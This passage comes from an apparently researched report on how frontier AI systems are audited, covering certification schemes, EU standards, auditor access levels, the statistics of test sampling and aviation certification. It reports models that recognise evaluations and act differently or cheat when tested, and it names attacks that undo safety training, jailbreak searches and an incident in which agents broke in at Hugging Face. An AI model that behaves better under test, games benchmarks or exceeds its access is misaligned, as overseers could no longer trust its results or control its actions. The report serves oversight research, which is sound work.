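AIUC-1 comes closer to testing behaviour. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched it in 2025 as a certification for AI agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools. It has more than 50 controls in six domains: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. An auditor examines the vendor's controls and documents once a year. AIUC runs technical tests on the agent and repeats them every quarter.

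KPMG (2026) announced on 27 August that one of its AI platforms had earned the certificate, and reported more than 900 technical tests, including attempts to hijack the platform with malicious instructions. The new certificate complements the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate the firm already held, which covers the organisation rather than a particular product.

In October 2026, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and AIUC announced a joint offering that they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It pairs AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an accountant's examination of a service company's controls over security and related matters. The accountants' professional rules apply to the SOC 2 examination, while AIUC keeps control of its own certificate. Desai calls the pairing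 a promising step, but her firm, Schellman, was the first auditor AIUC accredited. The AICPA is revising the SOC 2 criteria, with comments open until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*).

A buyer should check what an AIUC-1 certificate covers. The security executive Lenny Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the scheme doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit, with which tools and data. A customer may be using a different configuration from the one that passed. Documents alone can satisfy some of the safety and society controls, so even AIUC-1 is partly a process standard.

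Zeltser is more worried about AIUC's incentives. The company writes the criteria, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. This gives them a real incentive to test well, but only for losses that the policies cover. An insurer can cap its payouts, so it has much less reason to worry about a catastrophe that harms millions of strangers, which is the kind of risk the Illinois audit addresses.

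### The European standards

The EU's AI Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms, and JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is turning them into technical standards. If a company follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). Following ISO/IEC 42001 does not give a company this presumption in the EU.

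The work is late. CEN and CENELEC accepted the European Commission's request in May 2023, more than a year before the Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal. Their deadline slipped from April 2025 to August 2026, according to a timeline from the Council of the EU. In October 2025, the two bodies decided to let a draft skip the formal vote if its public enquiry had a positive result. Comments from the enquiry would then be held for the next version of the standard. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this measure exceptional and temporary.

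The first standard to support the Act, EN 18286:2026, came out in July 2026. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires providers of high-risk AI to have. Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) lists it as in force from 14 October. However, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a standard brings the presumption of conformity only after the Commission has reviewed it and cited it in the Official Journal.

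A factsheet on Luxembourg's Portail Qualité counts 18 published JTC 21 standards and 35 in development. The published total overstates the committee's progress because it includes a report on environmentally sustainable AI and a standard on the competence of AI ethicists. Providers of high-risk systems are waiting for the standards on risk management, data quality, bias, cybersecurity and logging, which are still drafts.

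EN 18286 is also a process standard, but it is tied more closely to the law than ISO/IEC 42001. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the draft required a provider to identify every legal requirement that applies to each of its systems and choose a way to meet it. The later standards may contain few numerical limits. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) reports that the Commission's research centre has advised JTC 21 to write a small number of requirements that apply across sectors, and to add sector-specific ones only when strictly necessary. A single error limit is unlikely to suit both a hiring tool and a power grid controller. These standards are for high-risk systems, so they would not settle what a frontier developer should do about catastrophic risk.

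### The self-written rulebook

On catastrophic risk, auditors therefore mainly check developers against their own frameworks, and a developer can easily comply with a weak one. Norvale passed because it had promised "appropriate" safeguards without defining "appropriate". A legal duty to follow the framework could make this worse, because precise promises are easier to break and the company's lawyers will prefer vague ones. Illinois limits this by prescribing the subjects that a framework must cover, but it does not prescribe how strict the thresholds must be.

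Developers can also change their frameworks. OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework had four risk levels, from low to critical, and described its thresholds as "speculative". In April 2025, OpenAI replaced it with a version that has two levels, high and critical, and lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

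Developers have good reasons to revise their frameworks, since thresholds from 2023 would fit today's models poorly, but the competitor clause would make an auditor's job harder. The same release could breach the framework in March and comply with it in May because of something another company did in April. To check that the exception applied, the auditor would need to know how good the competitor's safeguards were, and an auditor hired by OpenAI has no right to see those. Meta's framework also defines acceptable risk partly by what competitors have deployed, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025).

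Homewood and colleagues propose that developers voluntarily hire outsiders to check whether the developers follow their own frameworks. They distinguish these compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, which would assess whether the framework and its implementation are good enough to control the risk. By May 2025, 12 companies had published frameworks, and two of them, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42, had committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

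The reviewer first has to turn the framework into something checkable. The cheapest option is to grade each commitment as written, but this leaves vague commitments open to generous interpretation. Alternatively, the company or a contractor can translate each commitment into an objective with specific controls, and the reviewer tests a random sample of those controls. The reviewer can also grade the maturity of each process on a five-level scale. For a commitment to forecast when models will reach dangerous capabilities, level 1 means little or no forecasting, while level 3 means that staff forecast consistently and management uses the results. A company would typically aim for level 3.

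In the paper's example of the control approach, the objective is to keep a model's safety case (a structured argument that the model is safe enough) accurate after release. The example lists five controls, including two designated monitors, a quarterly review of threats and a check-in meeting after each release. The reviewer marks each as implemented or not. These controls are far easier to audit than the objective, but a company could have all five in place and still have a safety case that is wrong. The company may also write the controls itself, so part of the original problem returns at a more detailed level.

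Reviews could be minimalist or comprehensive. In a minimalist review, which happens only when the company chooses, one of the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) looks at documents such as organisation charts and board minutes and grades the framework as written. The company discloses that the review took place but does not delay any actions in response. In a comprehensive review, an accounting firm and domain experts test a full set of controls every 12 months, using technical evidence as well as documents and interviews. The company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. A minimalist review would give outsiders almost no assurance, as the paper largely concedes, and would mostly be useful for getting companies used to the process.

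Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to increase compliance, partly because research in other settings found that employees tend to perform better when they anticipate an audit. It is unknown whether this holds at AI developers. Homewood and colleagues also take seriously the risk that staff will hide problems from a reviewer.

The paper's more useful suggestion may be to rewrite the frameworks, replacing optional commitments with "if-then" ones. Its example of an optional commitment is Anthropic's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions, which Anthropic would satisfy whether or not it consulted anyone. Norvale could promise not to release a model that gives usable help with more than 0.1% of the test requests until new safeguards bring the rate below that. Its framework would then contain a performance requirement, and the 0.42% result would block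 the release. Norvale would still choose the 0.1% limit, so somebody else would have to judge whether it was strict enough.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to also apply regulations and industry best practice when making that judgement. This is sensible, but for now a handful of frontier developers set most of the best practice.

### NetChoice's objection

NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, argued that the Illinois audit could not work at all. NetChoice (2026) made the case in testimony to a House committee on 26 May, while SB 315 was still a bill. The argument runs roughly as follows:

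1. The bill requires competent auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards.
2. For frontier model safety, there are no such standards, no established methods and no certified auditors.
3. Companies cannot comply with standards that do not exist, yet they face penalties of up to $3 million.
4. The bill leaves key terms undefined, including "unreasonable" catastrophic risk and "meaningful" human oversight.
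5. Auditors cannot judge compliance with undefined terms, so the audit would be theatre even if standards and auditors existed.

An existing assurance standard, ISAE 3000, could govern how auditors of AI developers do their own work. But it requires suitable criteria to judge the developer against, and frontier AI lacks both settled criteria and tested methods for applying them.

A legislature can pass a mandate before the standards exist, and the mandate can cause people to write them, as the EU's did. But the European case supports NetChoice on timing. The first standard took more than three years from the Commission's request, and the EU postponed the high-risk duties. Illinois allowed about 18 months between the governor's signature and the start of the audit duty. NetChoice also complained, fairly, that the bill set out no path for developing standards, whereas the EU asked particular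 bodies to write them.

NetChoice suggested an independent study of whether the necessary standards and auditors could realistically exist, and suggested that any audit duty start only after they did. A duty with no start date would give companies that dislike audits a reason to be slow to help develop the standards. A fixed date that the legislature could postpone once, based on published evidence, would solve most of the timing problem.

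The objection about undefined terms is stronger, because time alone will not fix it. NetChoice asked whether a 0.1% chance of catastrophe would be reasonable, or 0.01%, and whether meaningful oversight means that a human reviews every decision or every tenth one. The usual reply is that auditors in other fields routinely judge loosely defined terms. Financial auditors decide whether a company's accounting estimates are reasonable and whether there is substantial doubt about its survival over the next year, without a set percentage for either. They can do this fairly consistently because they have detailed accounting standards, past cases and many similar companies to compare. An auditor deciding whether a risk of catastrophe is unreasonable has hardly any of these, so two competent auditors might differ by a factor of ten with no accepted way to settle the disagreement.

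But much of the Illinois audit doesn't depend on such terms. An auditor can check whether Norvale tested a model, published the required summary and gave reasons for changing its framework. The auditor can also check any numerical threshold in the framework. NetChoice's conclusion is therefore wrong for definite commitments, although its premises about missing criteria and undefined terms were largely true in May 2026 and still are.

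The conclusion mostly holds for a ban on "unreasonable" risk that leaves the word undefined. Someone has to define it before different auditors can apply it consistently, and if the developer does so in its framework, it is again setting the standard it is audited against. If nobody defines it, the auditor can report that it could not determine compliance, an option Homewood and colleagues mention for commitments too vague to assess.

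## What access and testing can show about an AI system

Even with definite criteria, an auditor needs relevant evidence. In the Norvale example, the bank's limit allows the model to give usable help with at most 0.1% of disguised hacking requests, so the auditor has to query the model to check it. Norvale also promised to show test results to a safety committee, and querying the model would not reveal whether the company kept that promise. The auditor's conclusions therefore depend heavily on what the developer lets the auditor see.

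### Seven kinds of evidence

Until early 2024, as far as the public knew, outside auditors mostly tested leading models by sending them questions and reading the answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argued that auditors needed more than this "black-box" access. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets auditors inspect the model's weights and its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) and retrain the model. "Outside-the-box" access covers training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results.

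An auditor at Norvale might use the following evidence:

| Evidence | A claim it could support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the deployed model | The product gave usable help with 42 of 10,000 test requests | Failures on requests that nobody tried |
| A version without safeguards | The model can write working attack code if the filters fail | How often the filters fail |
| Weights and activations | Brief retraining does not bring back a dangerous skill | Skills that current methods can't find |
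| Training data and records | The training data did not include the test questions | Whether the records are complete |
| Logs | The company ran the test before the release | Anything the company did not log |
| Documents | The committee approved the release and gave reasons | Whether practice matched the paperwork |
| Staff interviews | Engineers know the approval step and use it | Whether staff feel free to speak |

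Queries are better at proving that a problem exists than that it doesn't. One answer containing working attack code shows that the model can produce it, whereas a thousand refusals may only show that the auditor used poor prompts. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) nonetheless defends black-box access as the necessary minimum. It points out that queries give concrete evidence about the actual system under audit, work whatever its internal design and are easy to repeat.

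If Norvale's product refuses a request, an auditor who can only query the finished product can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or a filter caught the request. Testing a version that has no filters and is trained to comply with every request helps to settle this. The difference matters because someone who steals the weights can run the model without Norvale's filters.

With white-box access, an auditor can compute how each small change to an input would move the output towards a harmful answer, and use this to search for attacks far more efficiently than by guessing. Some of the strongest attacks on closed models in 2023 came from running this search on an open model and trying the results on the closed one. The auditor can also retrain the model on a few harmful examples. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which this nearly undid a model's safety training, which suggests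 that the training had hidden the dangerous skill without removing it.

A model's activations can sometimes support a claim that something is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a model panders to users' politics. With queries alone, the auditor could only collect examples in which it didn't. But if no classifier could predict from the activations whether the user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, the auditor would have stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander in this way. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect, and a classifier's failure may mean only that the auditor used the wrong one.

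Evaluators with access to training data can find problems at their source. Researchers who examined widely used public datasets found child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Code and settings from the developer also save evaluators time, because finding a good retraining configuration can take weeks or months, longer than most outside evaluators get.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats time as a separate kind of access, alongside access to the model and to information about it. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. A rushed evaluator may miss a dangerous skill, or may exaggerate one because there is no time to rerun a surprising result. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but explains the word only in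 general terms. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access with minimal information matches what the code calls best practice, grey-box access the state of the art, and white-box access "more innovative" processes. That reading sets a low minimum, because an evaluator with only black-box access cannot check most of the claims in the table.

Developers have reason to restrict access because an evaluator could leak the weights, carry know-how to another company or misuse a version without safeguards. But a developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let auditors run their analyses through an interface, or have auditors work in a secure room on its premises. Casper and colleagues compare working on site to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit sites in person.

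### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) based on the auditor's access, time and methods. At higher levels, the auditor needs more evidence and relies less on the company's word.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | Example of a supported claim | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, control over filters, selected documents and interviews | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably assists novel cyberattacks | Most of what the company says |
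| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, samples of training and test logs, decision records, staff in several departments | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that this release followed the rules | That the samples are representative and the company isn't deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | The company has made no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
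| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by several independent teams | The company kept to agreed training limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | That nobody has found an entirely new way to cheat |

Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice and count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits. They surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists grey-box access as typical for trusted third-party auditors, but the survey by Brundage and colleagues suggests that few outside evaluators of frontier models get it.

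Brundage and colleagues propose AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026 if companies invested in methods and in protecting their secrets. Their dates for AAL-3 (early 2027) and AAL-4 (late 2027) are much less certain. Their very rough estimates are that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the higher levels several million dollars a year. Any company large enough to fall under the Illinois law could afford AAL-2.

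The levels also address what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor correctly assesses what was examined but draws the wrong conclusion about the company. An auditor might test Norvale's public model thoroughly and never learn of an internal version with fewer restrictions and access to more tools, or might test the right model with last month's filter settings. At AAL-2, the auditor checks that the model under audit is the one customers use. At AAL-1, the auditor reaches conclusions about a single system and learns little about the rest of the company.

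AAL-1 would therefore be a poor fit for the Illinois audit, which checks whether a company followed its framework across all its frontier models. The auditor needs release records and interviews with several departments, which are part of AAL-2. AAL-1's label, "limited assurance", is also not equivalent to the IAASB's term, since Brundage and colleagues concede that AAL-1 work would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields.

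### What a clean test run proves

If an auditor sends a model 3,000 harmful requests and the model refuses them all, the result puts an upper limit on the model's failure rate, but that limit is higher than many readers would guess.

Let p be the true failure rate and n the number of independent tests. The chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

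(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 3,000 clean tests, the bound is about 3/3,000, or 1 failure in 1,000. If people make 100 million such requests a day, the result is compatible with up to 100,000 failures a day. The true number may be zero, but these tests can't show that. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take about 300 million clean tests. Aviation has a similar problem, where the same kind of calculation can require a billion hours of testing.

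Financial auditors use the same formula with a looser limit. Suppose a company requires a second manager to approve every payment, and the auditor wants 95% confidence that staff skipped this step for no more than 5% of payments. A random sample of 59 payments with no exceptions is enough, because if staff had skipped the step 5% of the time, the chance of finding no exceptions would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. With 58 payments the chance is 5.1%, slightly above the 5% allowed.

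A 5% failure rate is tolerable there because a skipped approval doesn't usually mean a wrong payment, and the auditor also tests the amounts. It may not be tolerable at an AI developer. Suppose Norvale approved 20,000 requests for access to its model weights last year. If an auditor sampled 59 of them and found no failures, 1,000 approvals could still be improper, and one could be enough for a thief to steal the weights. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the auditor would have to check nearly 3,000 records.

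An auditor can check some claims without sampling. The developer in the report's first example had eight releases in the year, so its auditor could check all eight. Checking whether a company did what it promised often involves a short list of events like these, but a model can receive an almost unlimited number of possible inputs, so an auditor can test only a sample of its behavior.

### When tests differ from use

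Both bounds assume that the auditor draws items independently and at random from the population the opinion covers. A financial auditor with a full list of payments can come close to this, but an auditor of a model usually can't, for three reasons.

The tests may be too alike to count separately. If the auditor made the 3,000 requests by rewording 30 basic ones 100 times each, and the model treats all rewordings alike, there are only 30 tests. The bound is then about 10% (3/30), a hundred times higher than the 0.1% calculated from 3,000 tests.

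The tests may also leave out part of real use. If 1% of requests are in a language missing from the tests, and the model fails on a fifth of those, the failure rate in use is at least 0.2%, twice the supposed upper bound. The model could still pass every test, and adding more tests in the languages already covered would not reveal the problem.

There is a similar gap when auditors test the model alone but customers use it with search, memory and other software. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 works on audits of whole AI systems and found few measures aimed at failures between components. It cites an earlier count in which more than 57% of responsible-AI measures targeted the model and only 3% targeted the full system.

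The third reason is that an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. Suppose one odd string of characters disables a model's safeguards. Random tests will almost certainly never include it, but the attacker will include it in every request, so the safeguards will fail every time. Even without such a string, an attacker can keep rephrasing a request until one version works, as in the Norvale example.

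The 59-item sample can fail in the same way. If managers know which payments the auditor will pick, they can tidy up those files. If they keep improper payments off the list, the sample represents only the payments they listed. Financial auditors guard against this by choosing the items themselves and checking that the list is complete. An AI auditor can do the same with logs, but no one can make a complete list of the attacks that people will invent.

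Auditors testing for misuse do better to look for the worst case, using skilled attackers and white-box tools if possible. If five experts fail to break a safeguard in two weeks, the auditor can report that fact, but not a probability that the safeguard will fail. Readers can then compare the experts' effort with the effort they expect from a real attacker.

For ordinary failures, the obvious remedy is to sample real use. Vadlamani and colleagues propose treating the audit as a continuing statistical estimate of how likely a deployed system is to break a stated constraint. This would solve the problem of unrepresentative tests, but the results would come too late to inform a release decision. The audit also needs a way to identify failures among millions of real answers. If it uses a classifier that misses half the failures, the estimated failure rate will be half the true rate.

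### Models that recognise tests

Auditors can no longer safely assume that the results of black-box audits match how a system behaves in practice, because models can often distinguish tests from real use and sometimes act differently when they detect a test. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* maintained in 2024 that these results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behavior in practice.

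Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, directly measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use, using 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model's score is the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Needham and colleagues (2025) had reported scores of up to 0.83 for nine models, and up to 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work, but the two studies' scores aren't directly comparable because their transcripts and questions differ. Li and colleagues also found that which model wrote a transcript affects how real it looks to all the models judging it, and this can change the rankings.

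Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that the test awareness of Chinese models rose within a few months from near zero to close to that of American models.

Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. During the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the share of transcripts in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80%, according to Anthropic figures that Li and colleagues cite. A model's written reasoning doesn't capture all of its test awareness. In June 2026, Anthropic called this awareness in its Mythos 5 model significant and "not always verbalized".

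A model may recognise that it is being tested without saying so, and researchers can look for signs of this in its activations. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that such signs appeared in about 26% of problems from one coding benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that test awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company barely estimated how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. To correct a test score, an auditor would need both estimates.

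The evidence on direction is mixed:

- OpenAI and Apollo Research found that suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested made it act covertly more often, and that adding such reasoning had the opposite effect, as Vishwarupe and colleagues recount.
- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's only went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative.
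- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models at OpenAI and found that all six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use.
- *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing stated awareness had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models.

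Hsu and Arnesen's explanation may reconcile some of this. In their experiment, telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The line that peralice added may have worked for the same reason, since it named the benchmark's purpose as well as disclosing the test. If so, a model could look safer than it is when it guesses the purpose correctly and less safe when it guesses wrongly, so an auditor couldn't correct for this by lowering every score by a standard amount.

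Models may also behave differently depending on who appears to be asking. Researchers at the nonprofit lab Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying the user's apparent identity. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. Older models' reasoning sometimes included explicit references to recognising the user, but newer models' reasoning doesn't, which makes the effect harder to detect.

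### What this does to an opinion

Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the rate of a behaviour in tests minus its rate in use. In their invented example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and the developer claims a rate in use of no more than 10%. If other evidence suggests a differential of −20 percentage points, because the model behaves better in tests, the rate in use is 5 + 20, or 25%, so the claim is false even though the test result appears to support it.

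A single average score can't show whether a model behaves differently in test-like and realistic settings. A model that misbehaves in every test-like setting and never in realistic ones scores 50% if the auditor mixes the two equally, and so does a model that misbehaves half the time in both. The auditor has to report the results for each setting separately, and the realistic setting must be realistic enough that the model can't distinguish it from real use.

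Some claims hold even if a model recognises that it is being tested. If Norvale's model writes working attack code in a test, it can write attack code. The bank's criterion still applies, since it set a limit on one particular test, but passing that test would be weaker evidence of what the bank's own staff will see. Claims that a bad behaviour such as deception is rare in use are most at risk, because this is the behaviour a model has the most reason to hide when it recognises a test.

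An auditor who has only observed the model's behaviour in tests should limit the opinion to those tests. If the criterion concerns behaviour in use, and the auditor cannot estimate how much that differs from behaviour in tests, the auditor should issue a qualified opinion or a disclaimer of opinion under the IAASB's rules. A clean opinion with a caveat in the small print would mislead most readers.

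More access can narrow the gap between tests and real use. With white-box access, an auditor can look in the activations for signs that the model has detected a test, and try suppressing them. With logs, the auditor can compare tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors must find ways to sample a model's behavior when it hasn't detected that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that sampling random interactions doesn't let auditors anticipate new problems. Both points seem right. For some dangers, an auditor may also have no realistic baseline, because few ordinary users ask for help with something like a nerve agent.

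### Staff who can speak to evaluators

An auditor depends more on the people who built and tested the model when the evidence from its behaviour is weaker. Chiodo thinks access to people matters most, and that an auditor with a million documents and nobody to explain them can't get anything done. Staff can say which test results surprised them, which safeguards engineers routinely bypass and which documents nobody reads. The Illinois law entitles the auditor to "materials", a word that doesn't clearly include interviews.

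Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams and a right to publish. Anthropic could redact sensitive information, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. Chiodo worries that evaluators who work alongside a company's staff and socialise with them would find it hard to criticise the company. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), a METR review published in October, describes how three weeks of deep access revealed gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents.

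Interviews are of little use if staff are afraid to speak candidly, and a dispute at OpenAI the same month made that fear more plausible. The company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said, without giving details, that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

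Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ensuring that AI systems can still be monitored. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also wrote that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

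The public record doesn't show who is right. A company can have good reason to dismiss someone who improperly shares secrets, even with an evaluator it invited. But whichever account is true, staff who don't know what they may share will probably say less to the next evaluator. The engagement letter could reduce this problem by stating what staff may tell the auditor, allowing interviews without managers present and barring retaliation for anything said within those terms. If the company refuses these terms, the auditor should give less weight to the interviews and say so in the report.

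## Aviation: numerical safety targets and checks delegated to the manufacturer

Airliner certification sets a numerical limit on dangerous failures, and frontier AI has no equivalent. A system failure that would destroy the aircraft should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can confirm such a low rate by testing, so regulators rely on engineering analysis, evidence about how the manufacturer worked, and experience with earlier aircraft. They also let the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking. Airliners approved this way have a very good safety record overall, but they include the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice within five months, killing 346 people.

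### From a hazard to an approved aircraft

When a manufacturer adds a computer that can move an airliner's control surfaces, its engineers first ask what would happen if the computer stopped working or moved a surface when it shouldn't. The second kind of failure is often more serious, according to *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011). The engineers assign each failure a severity class, which determines how rare the failure must be.

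The table combines the limits in the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024) with the software levels in DO-178B, an industry guideline that Rushby describes.

| Class | Effect | Highest rate per flight hour (order of magnitude) | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 10⁻³ | D | 28 |
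| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C | 57 |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ | B | 65 |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A | 66 |

The figure of 10⁻⁹ is a guideline, and the FAA treats a calculation that meets it as "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance. The regulation requires that a catastrophic failure be "extremely improbable" and not result from any single failure. Engineers must therefore assume that each component will fail, however reliable it is, and show that the aircraft would survive.

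Rushby gives one way to derive the number. Suppose 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, which makes about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has 10 systems, and each system has 10 potentially catastrophic failures, there are 100 ways to lose an aircraft. To expect no more than about one loss in the life of the whole fleet, the limit for each failure is:

1 / (10⁷ hours × 100) = 10⁻⁹ per hour

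Manufacturers now build thousands of some aircraft types. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft flown in the same way would accumulate about 500 million hours, and 100 kinds of failure, each occurring at exactly the limit, would cause about 50 aircraft losses. Most failures are presumably much rarer than the limit allows, but the target is less demanding for a popular aircraft than it sounds.

For the software, DO-178B lists objectives such as planning the work, reviewing the design and tracing every requirement to code and tests. People outside the development team must carry out some of these tasks. DO-178C, issued in 2012, keeps the same levels, has 71 objectives at Level A, and adds supplements on newer programming methods.

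If the FAA accepts the evidence for the whole aircraft, it issues a type certificate for the design. The manufacturer needs a separate production approval, which covers the factory's quality system, and each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate. Once the aircraft is in service, the manufacturer must report certain defects and the FAA can order repairs across the fleet.

### Why testing cannot prove the target

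By the 3/n rule, it takes about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours. One computer running day and night would need about 340,000 years.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, works through a stricter case, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a 10-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so waiting for a single failure would take 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. If engineers fix a fault during testing, they have a new program, and the earlier hours no longer count directly as evidence about it.

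One shortcut is to track how quickly a program improves as engineers remove bugs, and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% over six bug removals. On the fitted trend, the program would reach the target after 23 removals. But the last of those bugs would appear so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence).

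Cheap computing has helped less than one might hope. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached much the same conclusion as Butler and Finelli. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they agreed that engineers could by then simulate far more operation than before. The main doubt then becomes whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the software's outputs can be trusted. AI evaluators have the same problem when they use one model to grade millions of another model's answers.

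Littlewood and Strigini thought regulators had three honest options when a system could not be shown to meet its safety target. They could refuse the system, accept it while admitting that their confidence in it was limited, or set a less strict target and defend it as a political decision about acceptable risk. They objected to setting an extreme numerical target and then accepting evidence that could not support it, which they thought DO-178B did. An AI safety framework that required "less than a one in a million chance of catastrophe" would likely face the same objection.

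### What other evidence adds

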